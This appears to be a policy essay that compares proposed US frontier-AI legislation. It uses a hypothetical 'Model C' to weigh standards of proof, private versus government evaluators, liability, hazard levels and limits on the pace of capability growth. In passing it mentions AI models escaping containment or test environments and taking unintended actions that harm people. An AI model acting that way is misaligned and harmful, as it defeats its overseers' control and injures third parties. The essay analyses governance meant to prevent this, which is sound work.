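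Safety advocates had several other complaints. Evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI therefore expected evaluators to compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. The draft would also override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make models harder to block than they are under existing law.

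Hashim agreed with most of the criticism, though he thought the draft handled company security better than July's FRONTIER and noted that it covers models that escape containment and automated AI research. He saw the draft as the work of a company that wanted to protect itself after the executive branch had treated it capriciously. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later policy proposals would address some of the other problems.

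Anthropic's preference for a judge is understandable, since a court would have made Commerce explain its letter in June. Federal judges can also act within a day in an emergency. But the draft combines a court with several other obstacles, including the word "imminent", the lack of deference and the one-sided list of harms. Congress could keep the court and drop some of the others, for example by letting Commerce stop a model for two weeks on its own authority while a judge considers the evidence. That would protect companies against arbitrary orders without requiring the government to win a scientific argument before acting.

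### MONITOR and SAFE: the developer has to wait

Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues call this a full licensing regime and say it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The evidence about Model C is the same as before, but if the regulator can't decide, the model stays off the market. The developer therefore has a strong reason to pay for a bigger trial, whereas under the other approach it has some reason not to, since clearer evidence could lead the regulator to stop the model.

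In his September article *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff had argued that companies should have "truly independent monitors" inside them. His bill relies on private verification organisations, while the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. These evaluators would test models before a company deployed them to customers or internally, so Model C's developer might have to wait before its own engineers could use it.

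SAFE would require models to meet safety standards set by the government, and whether Model C passes would depend on how those standards are worded. It would pass a standard that tests must not show a statistically significant improvement in novices' success, because the interval includes 1. It would fail a standard that tests must rule out a doubling of novices' success, because the interval goes up to 6.4. Both standards sound reasonable, but the first gives developers an incentive to run small trials, which rarely find a statistically significant effect.

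Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer published an outline for AI safety legislation in November. Maloy said companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before a model is widely used, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. Jacobs described a narrower emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

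The difference between the two powers would matter a lot at first. Hashim and colleagues report that the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the bill would take 18 months to come into force. Until then, officials could stop a model only by showing an urgent danger, so Model C would probably go on sale. Eighteen months is about the time between Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 and the UK AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. July's FRONTIER was somewhat quicker, giving officials 180 days to write the main rules and large developers a year to publish their safety frameworks. Some delay is hard to avoid because a government that wants its own evaluators has to hire them, but Congress could start testing with the few largest companies.

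SAFE would also hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Under a liability law, nobody has to decide in advance whether Model C is dangerous. If it causes harm, a court assigns the cost afterwards, when it has much more evidence. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators were considering a related approach, which combines a legal "duty of care" for AI companies with a power to block releases. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful even where no test exists. But it works badly for the largest disasters, because no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and a company that went bankrupt would pay very little of it.

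### Limiting how fast models improve

SAFE would go further than the other bills by letting CAISI require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to developing frontier models, and to keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. They call SAFE the first bill to deal directly with the pace of development and with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

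A company could stay below every threshold for dangerous skills and still break a bound on growth, because the bound applies to how quickly models improve rather than how good they are. The argument for regulating pace is that testing, lawmaking and building defences take time. If models improve so fast that each evaluation is out of date before anyone has read it, even an accurate evaluation of Model C gives officials little information about the model that will replace it.

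But somebody would have to measure the growth. Suppose CAISI ruled that capabilities must not improve more than twice as fast as they did in 2024 and 2025. METR's estimate for Anthropic was about twice that pace, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, so nobody could tell whether the company had broken the rule. A company could also save up its improvements and release them together, or progress slowly on the official measure while moving quickly on everything else.

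Limits on inputs would be easier to enforce. CAISI could limit the computation a company uses for experiments each month, or require a person to approve each large training run. Limits on computation become less effective as methods improve, but they would still be a sensible place to start. CAISI could measure capability growth to see when the limits on inputs need changing.

A limit on pace also affects competition. If it lets every company improve by the same amount each year, the leader keeps its lead. If it applies only to the leaders, their rivals catch up, including foreign companies that Congress can't regulate.

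### Hazard levels

A finding can lead to responses other than approval or prohibition. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes government hazard levels for AI, modelled on those for nuclear facilities and biosafety.

Biologists work with microbes at four biosafety levels. A harmless strain of *E. coli* needs little more than gloves and a clean bench, while Ebola needs a sealed laboratory and full-body suits. The US Department of Energy categorizes its nuclear facilities by how far serious harm could spread if radioactive material escaped, before accounting for equipment meant to contain it. Both systems assess the hazard separately from the precautions and state in advance which precautions each level requires.

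The biosafety system also has a useful rule for unclear evidence. If a newly discovered microbe closely resembles one at the highest level, American guidance lets work continue but tells laboratories to handle the microbe at that level until they know enough to move it. Anthropic, whose "ASL" levels borrowed from biosafety, did much the same with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. For Model C, the rule would mean tight security and strong filters on biology questions until a larger trial produced results. That seems a better response to a 40% chance of danger than a ban or an unrestricted release.

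Other parts of the analogy are weaker. A model's abilities depend on the tools and computation its user has, so its level could change without any change to the model. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and a virus in a freezer does not become more lethal when software improves. Biologists have also studied the differences between microbes for decades, while developers release new models every few months.

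The biggest difference is that biosafety levels govern how a laboratory handles something dangerous, while AI companies want to sell millions of people access to hazardous models. Rules for containment offer little guidance on safe release, so the comparison works best for stolen weights, internal use and escapes from a test environment. For public release, government would need further rules about which customers may use which abilities, and published weights would have no containment at all.

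### The cost of each mistake

A government that stops a safe model deprives its developer of income and everyone else of the model's benefits. The June ban on Anthropic's models, for example, may have left some software flaws unrepaired. Repeatedly stopping safe models would discourage investment and send customers to foreign or open-weight models that American officials can't switch off. The developer can usually put the model back on sale, but it can't recover the lost months, and a few months can be most of a model's useful life.

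A dangerous model may cause no harm for a while after its release, because nobody has misused it yet. If somebody does, the harm falls mostly on people who had no part in the decision to release it, and some of it is permanent.

A simple calculation shows how the two costs should affect the standard of proof. Suppose that holding back Model C for 90 days would cost $2 billion if it is safe, and that releasing it would cost an average of $20 billion if it is dangerous. Stopping it is the better bet when the expected cost of a wrong release is greater than the expected cost of a wrong stop:

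*p* × 20 > (1 − *p*) × 2, so *p* > 1/11, or about 9%

If Model C has a 40% chance of being dangerous, the expected cost is $8 billion for releasing it and $1.2 billion for stopping it. On these invented figures, officials should stop it even though it is probably safe. A standard of "more likely than not" gives the right answer only when releasing a dangerous model costs the same as stopping a safe one.

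Opponents of pre-release approval can use the same formula. If Model C would help defenders so much that a 90-day delay costs $30 billion, the cut-off rises to 60% and the developer should be free to sell it. Opponents can also object that officials will exaggerate the danger, because a regulator who approves a disastrous product may lose their job, while one who delays a useful product usually faces little criticism. This long-standing objection to drug regulation applies less well to frontier AI, whose developers are large, well connected and quick to complain, and whose customers notice at once when a product disappears.

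A mistaken stop also costs more the longer it lasts. If a 90-day stop costs $2 billion and a permanent one costs $60 billion, the break-even chance of danger rises from 9% to 75%. It therefore makes sense to let officials impose a brief pause on weak evidence but require much stronger evidence for a lasting ban. FRONTIER's two kinds of order come close to this, except that "imminent" refers to how soon the harm would occur, whereas the calculation depends on its probability and size. The bill's comparison of benefits and risks, which it assigns only to the verification organisations, would suit the Secretary's decision better.

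### Who gains from the wording

Large developers gain most from uniform rules that are hard to change. July's FRONTIER would have stopped states from adding new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, displacing much of the law in California, New York and Illinois. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thought its June predecessor was the best federal framework proposed so far, but judged that as written it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. None of the three bills in Congress in December overrides stronger state laws. Jacobs calls SAFE "a floor – not a ceiling", so a state could still stop Model C after federal officials had cleared it, and companies would still face the patchwork of state rules they wanted to avoid.

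Licensing is easier for the biggest companies, which can afford the lawyers and testers. A $5 million evaluation is trivial for a company that spends $10 billion, but it could lead one that spends $50 million to give up. A first-time applicant would also have no record with the regulator.

July's FRONTIER protected smaller developers by requiring an outside verification organisation only for those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. If a smaller company built Model C, the Secretary could still stop it, but no outside evaluator would have a duty to report a danger. The regulator could raise the size and compute thresholds but not lower them, so it could not remove a smaller company's exemption by changing the rules, however capable that company's models became.

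Publishers of open-weight models have the most at stake in the timing of a decision. An emergency order can't recall Model C once they have published it, and if an order expires after 90 days, they can publish then. Officials who worry about open weights will therefore want to require approval before release, which these publishers most want to avoid. Liability also affects them differently from other developers. A company that runs its own model can watch for unintended actions and intervene, but a publisher could face claims over copies it can't monitor. FRONTIER excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. This helps publishers somewhat, but a court would have to decide what "materially" means in each case.

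Private evaluators have interests too. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that favours independent verification, praised July's version of FRONTIER in a statement collected by Capitol Releases and called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers". Under that version, an evaluator could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate precautions, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a good enough remedy. This gives evaluators a reason to be strict, but they also have a reason to be lenient because developers choose and pay them. Anthropic's draft removes the licence, and with it most of the pressure to be strict.

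The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which examines OpenAI's plan for federal regulation, suggests that government testers could be faster and more independent than a new private testing industry, since there are only about five frontier laboratories. That is a good argument for SAFE's approach as long as the number of laboratories stays small and the government can hire people who could earn far more at the companies they inspect.

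Loosely worded tests give regulators more power, but only if they have the staff to use it. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that an approval requirement is only as binding as CAISI's capacity allows. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes a related complaint about the July bill, whose new office would have to write the rules, license the evaluators, review confidential incident reports and advise on emergency orders. Under proposals that require officials to prove danger, Model C can go on sale if an understaffed office never examines it. If the developer needs approval instead, the same office keeps Model C off the market, or approves it without examining it properly because the company has been waiting for months.
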